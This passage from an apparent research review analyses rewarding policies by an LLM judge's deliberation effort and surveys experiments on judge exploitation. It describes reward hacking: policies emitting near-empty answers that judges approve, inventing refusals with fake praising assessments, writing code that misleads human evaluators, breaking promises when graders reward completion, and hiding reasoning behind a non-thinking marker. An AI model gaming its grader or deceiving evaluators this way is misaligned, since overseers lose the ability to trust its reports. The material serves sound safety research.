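The judge overrates the fluent error but still scores both correct answers above it. The discount reverses that order, so the fluent error receives the largest advantage and training pushes the policy away from the correct but intricate answer.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, defines a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the preference order of the true objective. By that definition, the judge's scores are adequate for this group, but discounting them by the confidence signal produces misspecified rewards.

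A large enough penalty does the same. With u = 1 − c, the fluent error outscores the correct intricate answer once k exceeds 0.10, and the correct plain answer once k exceeds 0.34. Shrinking toward a default is safer here, because the correct plain answer scores highest for any default between 0.62 and 0.90. That range includes the group's mean score of 0.76, although at that default the fluent error still outscores the correct intricate answer.

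The discount does more harm as selection gets stronger. Two of the four answers are correct. When they are ranked by the product cs, the top three include both correct answers, the top two include only one, and the top answer is wrong. Accuracy therefore rises from 50% to 67%, then falls to 50% and finally to zero. Ranking by s alone puts the two correct answers first.

This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical work on when this happens, which depends on the tails of the error (the difference between the measure and the goal). As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme quality, the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring cases falls toward zero ("weak" Goodhart) and then below it ("strong" Goodhart), at which point further selection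 does harm. The effect of an effort discount therefore depends on whether the quickest approvals go to unusually clear answers or to unusually persuasive wrong answers.

### Why effort can fall when only the verdict counts

Training can shorten the judge's deliberation even if the reward ignores it. To see why, suppose that one training step multiplies the probability p of each output by an exponential function of its reward:

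p′ = p · exp(ηR) / Z

where η is the size of the step and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a small step, exp(ηR) is close to 1 + ηR, so

p′ ≈ p · [1 + η(R − mean R)]

Multiplying by L and adding up over all outputs gives

change in mean effort ≈ η · Cov(L, R)

The covariance is negative when the judge tends to decide quickly on highly rewarded outputs. Using effort as a signal assumes that errors take longer to judge, so if the judge also gives errors lower scores, the covariance tends to be negative from the start.

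If the four outputs are equally likely, the mean effort is 825 tokens. The covariance of effort is −77 with s and −132 with cs, so a step of η = 0.1 reduces the mean by about 8 tokens with s and about 13 with cs. The same formula applies to accuracy if correctness counts as 1 and error as 0. The covariance of accuracy is 0.069 with s and 0.011 with cs, so the discount makes effort fall faster and removes most of the gain in accuracy.

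GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so correlations compare the designs more fairly than raw covariances do. The penalty here uses k = 0.5 and u = 1 − c.

| Reward | Covariance with effort | Covariance with correctness | Correlation with effort | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score s | −77 | 0.069 | −0.67 | 0.65 |
| Penalty, s − 0.5u | −143 | 0.064 | −0.88 | 0.43 |
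| Discount, cs | −132 | 0.011 | −1.00 | 0.09 |
| Shrinking toward the group mean | −31 | 0.018 | −0.85 | 0.53 |

For these outputs, the discounted reward is almost a straight-line function of trace length and says very little about correctness.

The covariances change as the policy changes. Suppose training has eliminated the wrong and intricate answer, leaving the other three equally likely. With s alone, the covariance with effort becomes slightly positive (+7), so effort stops falling, and the covariance with correctness remains positive at 0.011. With cs, the covariance with effort is still −79, and the covariance with correctness is now −0.057. The discount, which looked harmless in the first steps only because they also removed a bad answer, now trains the policy to be wrong.

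Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact version of this result. They define a trait as any measurable property of an input and output, and ω as the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. If T is the average level of the trait and t the level for one output, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, t) + E[ω · Δt]

The averages are over the old policy's outputs. This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The covariance measures the effect of selection among outputs, and the other term measures changes in the trait level of a given output. That second term is zero when a frozen judge always uses the same effort on the same text.

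Soubki and colleagues call it "hitchhiking" when a trait that the reward does not target spreads or declines. In one experiment, they trained a model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from a user. The reward depended only on correctness. They then measured how often changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer to match. When the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, this influence stayed near zero. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs when the training suggestions were right 50% of the time, and in two of three runs at each of 75% and 90%.

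A suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess among four options, so following it earns nothing extra. Above that level, agreeing with the user correlates with reward, so agreement can become more common even though it isn't directly rewarded. A judge's effort could change in the same way. Runs with the same reward and the same quality of suggestions still led to opposite outcomes.

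The final estimates from the equation differed from the measured changes by less than 0.016 on average. Because the equation is an identity, this comparison tests only the sampling method. Soubki and colleagues stress that the equation accounts for changes between two checkpoints and does not forecast a whole training run, which is consistent with the three-output case above. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework intended to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

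### Easier to check or checked less

The judge's effort may fall because the policy has learned to write answers that are easier to check, which helps the judge, or because it has learned to write answers that the judge checks less, which misleads the judge. An effort signal rewards the policy in both cases.

Suppose an answer has six steps and the judge spends 200 tokens checking each, 1,200 in all. The policy could restructure the argument into two steps that each still take 200 tokens to check, or it could keep all six and write them so that the judge checks only two. In both cases the trace shrinks to 400 tokens and c rises from 0.30 to 0.67.

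Now suppose one step contains an error, and the judge notices it 90% of the time when it checks that step. If there are two steps and the judge checks both, it misses the error 10% of the time, as before. If there are six steps and it checks two at random, it checks the faulty step only a third of the time, so it misses the error 70% of the time.

Clearer writing and lighter checking raise the reward equally when the answer is correct, but clearer writing exposes the mistake in a wrong answer, so only lighter checking gets a wrong answer approved quickly. The harm should therefore be concentrated in questions that the policy can't answer correctly. On those questions, the group may contain no correct output to outscore the persuasive errors, and GRPO then gives a positive advantage to the highest-scoring error. If most of the training questions are easy, an improvement in average clarity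 could hide this harm.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a causal form of Goodhart's law in which the measure and the goal share a common cause, but optimizing the measure doesn't change that cause. Its example is unit tests (small programs that check code). Tests usually accompany good code because careful development produces both, but a model can write passing tests without the careful development. Likewise, a difficult question produces both errors and long deliberation, and shortening the deliberation doesn't make the question easier. The analogy is incomplete because a policy can sometimes simplify its own argument, which reduces both effort and the risk of error.

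A reward based only on the judge's verdict already favors outputs that the judge checks less, if further deliberation would have led the judge to find a mistake. Adding the effort signal increases the reward in those cases, and also rewards less checking when further deliberation would not have changed the verdict.

### Removing the incentive to control effort

Causal influence diagrams make the two rewards explicit. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the agent's decision, its utility and the variables between them as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its utility.

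Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions, even though the designers only wanted it to match them. To isolate the effect of changed opinions, they ask how many clicks a default post would get from a user whose opinions another post had already changed.

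For a judge, the corresponding calculation keeps the output and its score fixed and changes only the effort. If the judge had spent 200 tokens instead of 1,200 on the correct intricate answer, the product cs would have been 0.737 instead of 0.271. The difference, 0.466, is the value of controlling effort. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper on the same framework, uses this kind of difference as a first approximation to a control incentive.

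When effort is used as a confidence signal, a policy's output can affect its reward by changing how much effort the judge spends, and so how confident the judge is taken to be. The output can also affect the verdict through effort, because a judge that stops early may miss something. Removing the signal eliminates only the first effect.

These diagrams show what an optimal policy would do, while the covariance describes how a training step affects the outputs the policy already writes, so the two can differ. Effort can fall through hitchhiking even if the policy has no incentive to control it, and a strong incentive has no effect while the judge spends equally long on all of the policy's outputs.

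*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes training an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through a variable the designers want to protect. A designer could approximate this by having the judge grade a fixed reference answer to each question and computing c from the judge's effort on that answer. The confidence would then reflect the question, so the policy could not change it by writing differently.

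This works only if c enters at the right point. When all outputs in a group share the same c, multiplying their scores by it also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay exactly the same:

(cs − c · mean) / (c · standard deviation) = (s − mean) / standard deviation

The designer has to multiply the advantages by c after GRPO has computed them. The policy then learns less from questions on which the judge is unreliable, and training doesn't favor answers that get quicker verdicts than others in the same group. However, c can no longer single out one suspicious answer among several to the same question. The design also doesn't guarantee that the judge's effort stays constant. The paper distinguishes having no incentive to influence a variable from having no influence on it, and selection on s could still change the judge's effort on the policy's outputs.

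### When the judge and the policy share weights

So far the judge has been frozen. When one model both solves and judges, as in COSE, an update may change how much effort the judge spends on the same text, so the term E[ω · Δt] in the Price equation is no longer zero.

Suppose training makes the shared model 20% terser in everything it writes, including its judging traces. The mean effort for the four outputs falls from 825 to 660 tokens and the mean confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.57, although the outputs are the same and the judge is no more accurate. If the system sends verdicts that take more than 1,000 tokens to a stronger judge, it no longer sends the one on the correct intricate answer, which used to take 1,200 tokens and now takes 960.

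Comparisons within a group cancel part of a uniform shift like this, but the shift still raises every update weight, so the system learns faster from every verdict, including the wrong ones. The drift could also go the other way. If training favors longer reasoning in the solver, the judge may start to write longer traces too and appear less sure.

A judge that shares weights with the model it evaluates also shares its blind spots. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that can't reliably solve a problem may also fail to recognize whether a solution is correct. The misconception that produced an error can also make the judge approve it quickly, which is the fast-and-wrong case from the drift-diffusion model. They add that larger models might produce more persuasive wrong judgments.

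Grading with a frozen copy of the original model would stop the drift in the judge. Soubki and colleagues did something similar with a 2-billion-parameter model. They measured features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, so the features of a given text could not change. The selection term alone then predicted the change at each step with a correlation of 0.98. But a frozen copy keeps the misconceptions the policy started with, and selection among outputs continues as before. Soubki and colleagues note that freezing part of a model may be impractical in realistic training.

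### When the signal helps

There is a good statistical argument for acting on uncertainty. Suppose the true quality of outputs has mean b and variance V, and the judge's score equals the true quality plus independent noise with variance N. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of quality given the score is

cs + (1 − c)b, with c = V / (V + N)

This is the shrinkage formula. If long deliberation indicates noisy scores, shrinking them gives a smaller average squared error than trusting them fully. The argument supports shrinking them toward a default near the average quality. It does not support the plain discount cs, which treats an uncertain score as evidence that the output is worthless.

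*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar weight to GRPO advantages. The uncertainty is the width of a reward model's prediction interval, not deliberation effort, but the paper's example shows what a useful signal would do. A user asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise and helpful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66. The bad answer is unusual, so its interval is wide, and the weight reduces its advantage to almost zero.

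Their formula only partly corrects the advantages because it still subtracts the unweighted mean, which the bad answer has inflated. The group variance is about 44. If the noise variance is 160 for the bad answer and negligible for the other three, the average noise variance is 40, leaving 4 for real differences. The bad answer's advantage drops to 0.13, but the good answer's falls from −0.15 to −0.5 because the formula now divides by a smaller standard deviation. If the formula instead subtracted a mean that used the same weights, about 5.5, the good answer's advantage would be positive.

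Pan and colleagues used fixed examples from three datasets and selected the half with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The reward model's predictions for that half were more accurate than any competing method's predictions for the examples it selected. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work and warn that a severe shift in the outputs during training may make the uncertainty estimates less reliable.

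The signal can also help in the four-output example. If the judge spends 900 tokens on the fluent error because it keeps returning to a step that doesn't follow, shrinking toward the group mean raises the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.65, for s alone, to 0.71. Shrinking beats the plain score whenever the judge spends more than about 630 tokens on that error. The discount cs beats it only above 1,000 tokens, because it also has to offset lowering the reward for the correct intricate answer. Whether the signal helps therefore depends mostly on how long the judge spends on persuasive errors.

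The statistical argument also requires c to keep its meaning while the policy changes. For a model's confidence in its own answers, a reward can enforce this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards that depend on both the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, and characterizes those that a model can't exploit by misstating its confidence. A quadratic rule shows how this can work. Let a right answer earn 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². A model that is right with probability p expects

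p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p. Overconfidence lowers the reward every time the model is wrong.

An effort signal carries no corresponding penalty. Under the discount cs, a higher c raises the reward for any answer the judge approves, whether right or wrong. To tie c to correctness again, a designer would have to re-estimate it during training from gold labels on the policy's current outputs. If verdicts after 200 tokens turned out to be no more reliable than verdicts after 1,200, the new estimate would give both the same confidence, and the fluent error would lose its advantage over the correct answers.

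## Training experiments in which a judge's verdict is the reward

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on a reward that depends on how long a judge reasoned, in tokens or seconds. COSE comes closest because it weights updates by the judge's token entropy, but Wei and colleagues did not report how often the judge was wrong. Xu and colleagues use the reward model's uncertainty rather than the judge's effort. Kaufmann and colleagues, Sawarni and colleagues, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) estimate rewards from how long people take to choose between given answers, and a policy in training cannot change those times.

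The evidence is indirect. In several experiments, researchers trained a policy on a judge's verdict alone and checked whether the approved outputs were correct. These experiments show how readily training finds outputs that a judge wrongly approves. They provide less evidence about whether the judge approved them quickly, because only one study measured the evaluators' effort before and after training, and its evaluators were people.

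### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme case, which happened by accident. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and replied yes or no, for a reward of 1 or 0. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the opening words of a solution, but the judge kept approving them.

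Zhao and colleagues then gave ten near-empty answers to a range of judges. On one set of general questions, the judge from the failed run approved them 51.4% of the time on average, compared with 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.9% for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Deliberation may not explain o1's low rate, because ordinary models did not become reliably safer, and sometimes became worse, when the researchers had them reason before the verdict or took a majority vote over several verdicts. Training helped more: a judge that also learned from 20,000 truncated solutions, labeled as wrong, rejected nearly all of these answers and still agreed closely with human graders.

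A 30-token answer gives a judge little to examine, so the verdict should be quick whether the judge approves the answer or notices the missing solution and rejects it. These results cover how often the judges approved, not how long they reasoned. The collapse does show that a policy can learn such an exploit without any reward for the judge's certainty, since every approval received the same reward.

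### Fluent wrong sums

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied errors that are harder to spot than near-empty answers, which a developer will notice after reading a few outputs. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each run used one of eight frozen judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for 12 policy-judge pairs in total. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. GRPO compared eight solutions to each problem, over 150 to 250 steps. The problems' known answers served as gold labels.

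These are results for some of the pairs on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps. In the last two rows, the reward was the gold label.

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
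| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Gold label | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Gold label | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, did not rise by as much as four points in any pair, and it fell with the weaker judges.

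The control runs with gold labels limit what the flat results can show about the judges. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points from gold rewards, so its lack of progress under the judges came from their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The pair whose acceptance rose from 57% to 91% used the 0.5B policy, so even a perfect reward might not have produced a measurable gain in that time. This limit does not apply to the steep falls in accuracy, because gold rewards left the 0.5B policy's accuracy almost unchanged, while two of the judges drove it below 10%.

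A developer could easily have missed this, because accuracy on the training problems rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four of these pairs and found that the policy's random samples had mostly converged on the answers that were already most probable. Training accuracy had started low because random sampling produced errors that the policy's most probable answer would have avoided.

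To compare judges, Wang computes a fooled fraction

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training. The 3B Qwen judge started by accepting 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and ended at about 86%, so h is about 0.81. For the 7B Qwen judge the share went from 16% to 47%, and h is about 0.37.

Judges that better separated right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end of it. The rank correlation between AUROC and the final h was −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less. But modest differences between judges on ordinary outputs became large on selected outputs. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829 on the smaller policy's original answers, and final fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. These judges come from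 different families, so something other than AUROC may explain part of the spread. Wang's attempt to forecast the spread from measurements taken before training was inconclusive.

Being much more capable than the policy did not visibly protect the 3B judge in a comparison that Wang planned in advance. The gap in ability was wider between the 3B judge and the smaller policy than between the 7B judge and the larger policy, yet the fooled fraction reached 0.3 after about 17 steps in the first pair and about 45 in the second. Twelve pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

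The wrong answers that the judge accepted were mostly ordinary solutions with a mistake. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82. An AI agent sorted 220 such answers by their first error: 127 followed a wrong plan, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread something in the problem.

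In 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not (124 tokens against 146 with the 3B Qwen judge, for example). A judge that writes more when it has more to check might have spent less effort on these shorter answers, so a length signal would have favored them. But a judge that redid the addition would probably have noticed that 5, 8 and 28 do not make 31. Wang's judges replied with a single token, which left no reasoning to measure, so the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

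### Rewards for a certain judge

Wang did not reward the bare verdict. The reward was

R = σ(aG + b), with G = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and Wang fitted a and b to answers from before training. With a = 1 and b = 0, a judge that leans toward "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 gives a reward of 0.6, and one that is 99% sure gives 0.99, although both would print "Yes". The soft score that Liu and colleagues used works the same way at the top of its scale, so both experiments reward the judge's certainty as well as its approval.

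GRPO can make this a strong incentive. If the judge accepts all four answers in a group, with rewards of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, the standard deviation is only 0.022, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These are as large as the advantages in a group where the judge accepts some answers and rejects others.

When a judge writes a single token, rewarding a higher probability of "Yes" is close to rewarding low deliberation effort, as measured by token entropy. The verdict's entropy is 0.67 nats when "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and 0.06 nats when it has a probability of 0.99, so an accepted answer gets a higher reward when the judge's entropy is lower. Wang's policies raised the scores of wrong answers. This result provides no evidence about trace length. It also doesn't show how much the reward for certainty contributed, because Wang didn't run a comparison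 with the printed verdict as the reward.

Other runs suggest that policies can learn to exploit a judge without this extra incentive. The policy that collapsed into near-empty answers trained on yes-or-no verdicts. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on pairwise judges, which compare two outputs and print which one is better. An output's reward was the share of the other outputs in its group that it beat, regardless of how sure the judge was, and these policies learned to exploit their judges too.

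### Judges that reason more

Wang's judges could not deliberate. Liu and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges in general instruction-following, where no program can check the answers. Their judges learned from about 164,000 outputs that the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, had marked from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the mark directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its mark. They then trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 − d²/81 for a mark d points away from the gold judge's, and −1 for a malformed one.

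The researchers then used each judge to train policies from three existing models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on about 117,000 prompts for up to 1,200 steps. They gave the reasoning judges as many processors as the policies, since every output needed its own judgment.

All policies trained on non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking, meaning their marks from the training judge rose while their marks from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's marks peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on the 14-billion-parameter judge. The first, a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, made no real difference at any of four strengths. The second was to give the judge rubrics, lists of criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt. The rubrics raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies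 still exploited it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' marks from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. To find out whether the amount of reasoning mattered, the researchers had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on the results. The table adds three of their other judges for comparison:

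| Judge | Average trace | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' marks from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, high effort | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Lower on average than with high effort |
| 8B, low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Suffered more from hacking than with medium effort |
| 4B, high effort | not given | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
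| 8B, trained with GRPO only | not given | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | none | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |

The policies also reached high marks from the low-effort judge sooner than from the medium-effort one, so the judge that deliberated less was easier to exploit.

The low-effort judge was also less accurate, which could explain the result on its own. But accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation. In the other rows, three judges agreed with the gold judge about equally well, at around 86, yet their policies fared quite differently, and the judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but failed. More reasoning isn't the whole explanation either, because the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone also reasoned before its verdict, and its policies still hacked it. That judge had no access to the gold judge's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues conclude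 that such access is essential.

The comparison is also between judges, so it does not test whether a given judge thinks longer about the outputs it gets wrong.

### High marks for deceptive outputs

The gold judge gave high marks to deceptive answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a policy that started from Llama-3.1-8B and was trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's verdicts as the reward, and all 100 used the same strategy. The policy made up a reason to refuse a harmless request, then added a fake independent assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge's instructions already warned against outputs written to win high marks. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to address this strategy, but the gold judge still gave such outputs high marks.

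The strategy also worked on other judges. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, this policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, but 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. A policy trained on a pairwise reasoning judge produced similar deceptive outputs and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Policies that started from the other two models scored lower on the benchmark.

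A judge that learns to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its blind spots. Outputs that fool the trained judge will then tend to fool the gold judge too, and the policy's gold scores will stay high despite the exploitation. In the effort comparison, the low-effort judge may have looked worse partly because its weaknesses differed from the gold judge's, so the gold judge could catch outputs that fooled the low-effort one. Human grading of the same outputs would show how much of the advantage of high effort is real. Wang found some evidence that exploits can be specific to a judge. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled a 3B Llama judge, while those that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 judges partly did.

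Liu and colleagues do not report whether the judges approved deceptive outputs quickly. They give a single average trace length for each level of effort and do not show how it changed as the policies learned. They print one judgment in full, in which the gold judge, set to high effort, gives a deceptive refusal the top mark. Its reasoning is about 190 words long, accepts the invented rule as real, and states that the output contains nothing adversarial. The student judge that learned from the gold judge's high-effort reasoning averaged 982 tokens, several times as much. If the printed case is typical, a signal that treats short reasoning as a sign of confidence would have marked such approvals as unusually trustworthy. But it is one example, chosen to illustrate the deception, and the average comes from a different judge. The reasoning judges wrote a trace for every output in training, so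 counting tokens by training step would have shown, with little extra work, how quickly they approved the deceptive outputs.

### Human evaluators on a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did measure effort, by timing people as they evaluated outputs from before and after training. Those people did not supply the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy on an automatic imitation of human ratings, because collecting ratings during training is expensive, and the policies in this study were trained that way.

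One policy answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward model was trained either on human judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. The other policy wrote programs and received a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

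| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely changed. When the researchers trained on true correctness, evaluators were far less likely to approve wrong outputs than after training on the imitations.

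The evaluators spent 558 seconds on each program after the policy was trained, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both times. False approvals of programs rose by 18 points while time rose by 3%, so a confidence estimate based on average time would hardly have changed.

This is partly because, after training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators could not easily find the error by reading. They relied on running tests, which the programs passed. One program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's own. The policy had made its work harder to check, and evaluators were still wrong after putting in the effort. This is a counterexample to the idea that outputs exploiting a judge must end its deliberation early.

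It is a weak counterexample, though. The time limits left little room for change, since people had at most three minutes per question and ten per program, and the average for programs was already close to the limit. The averages also combine approvals with rejections, so they could hide faster approvals of wrong programs. Most importantly, the reward did not favor speed. A larger reward for quick approvals would have given the policy an incentive to avoid tangled programs that people test at length.

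After the model was trained, more evaluators were also 100% confident in wrong answers to the questions, and more were 75% confident in wrong programs, although they had not decided faster. In Kiani and colleagues' experiment with moving dots, people who took longer were less confident. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the persuasiveness of the outputs seems to have affected confidence more than decision time did. However, the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from admitting they were unsure, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities.

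### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can exploit a judge without any information about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop that revised an agent to raise its score from a judge. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the agent's wording came to match phrases the judge favored, although nothing in the record of earlier revisions pointed to that weakness. The loop found the weakness by trial and error, which could also find outputs that the judge approves quickly.

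Training may also teach a policy to act on what it believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could be finished only with that tool.

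The copy of the late checkpoint that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, while the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two copies in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The documents described only what each party prefers, so the copies were not simply imitating a described behavior.

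Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. In 14 tests, they set the grader's preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear in two of the four tests they examined most closely and mixed in the other two. They found that any improvement in later checkpoints' ability to absorb or recall the documents did not adequately explain the change.

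With an effort signal, a policy that follows its beliefs about the grader could aim for quick approval as soon as it learned that slow approvals receive less reward, perhaps from documentation in its training data. It would not first have to stumble on outputs that are approved quickly. Højmark and colleagues did not test beliefs about deliberation, and acting on them would be harder than switching quotation marks, which a policy can see in its own output. A policy usually cannot see how long its judge took, so it would have to work out what kind of text makes a judge stop early.

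## Training experiments that reward brevity, certainty or ease of checking

Several groups have rewarded policies for short reasoning, certainty or solutions that are easy to check. Most of these rewards depend on the policy's own output, so the experiments show what training does to such a signal, but not how a judge would respond. A policy controls its own reasoning directly but can influence a judge's reasoning only through the text it submits.

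### Bonuses and penalties for reasoning length

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a model for English and eight Indian languages from the company Gnani.AI. In an unreleased branch of the project, they trained the policy on the scores of a 26-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of answers. The judge never saw the policy's reasoning, so its verdicts did not directly restrain the length of that reasoning, which drifted. The researchers tried three ways to control it:

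| Design | Effect |
|---|---|
| Bonus for the shortest trace | Average reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved |
| Target length, with a lower reward on both sides | Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the score on AIME fell by more than 25 points |
| Penalty only above a generous budget | The judge's scores held up, and reasoning was not drawn toward a target |

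In the first trial, no one could have told from the judge's score that the policy had stopped reasoning. The damage from the second design was visible on AIME, where a program can check the answers. A single target length also doesn't adjust for how much reasoning a problem needs. With the one-sided penalty, a policy that stays within its budget gains nothing by reasoning less. Raj and colleagues conclude that a model will learn to earn any bonus for an extreme value of something it can easily change.

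They also tried to balance the judge's influence by having programs grade 30% of the prompts, but that share shrank during training. The system discarded groups in which every output got the same reward, since they teach GRPO nothing. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all 16 attempts get the same result with probability

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

The chance that every output in a group gets the same grade is 44% when each output has a 95% chance of passing, but less than 0.01% when each has a 50% chance. The system discarded 35–49% of the program-graded groups but none of the judge-graded ones, because the judge had to rank one answer above the other. As a result, the intended 70:30 mixture of judge-graded to program-graded groups became roughly 80:20. An effort signal would probably have the same advantage over gold labels, since a judge rarely spends exactly the same effort on every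 output in a group.

### Reasoning outside the counted trace

A hybrid model chooses between reasoning at length ("thinking" mode) and writing the solution immediately ("non-thinking" mode). To save tokens, developers reward correct answers more in non-thinking mode, for example with 2 points instead of 1. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, studied how models exploit the higher reward. The training program identifies the mode from the first token, so a response that opens with the marker for the end of thinking counts as non-thinking. Some models learned to write that marker and then reason anyway, using words typical of reasoning such as "wait" and "alternatively".

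After its first stage of training, an earlier system called AutoThink wrote almost as much in non-thinking mode as in thinking mode, averaging 10,845 tokens compared with 11,976 on AIME problems from 2024.

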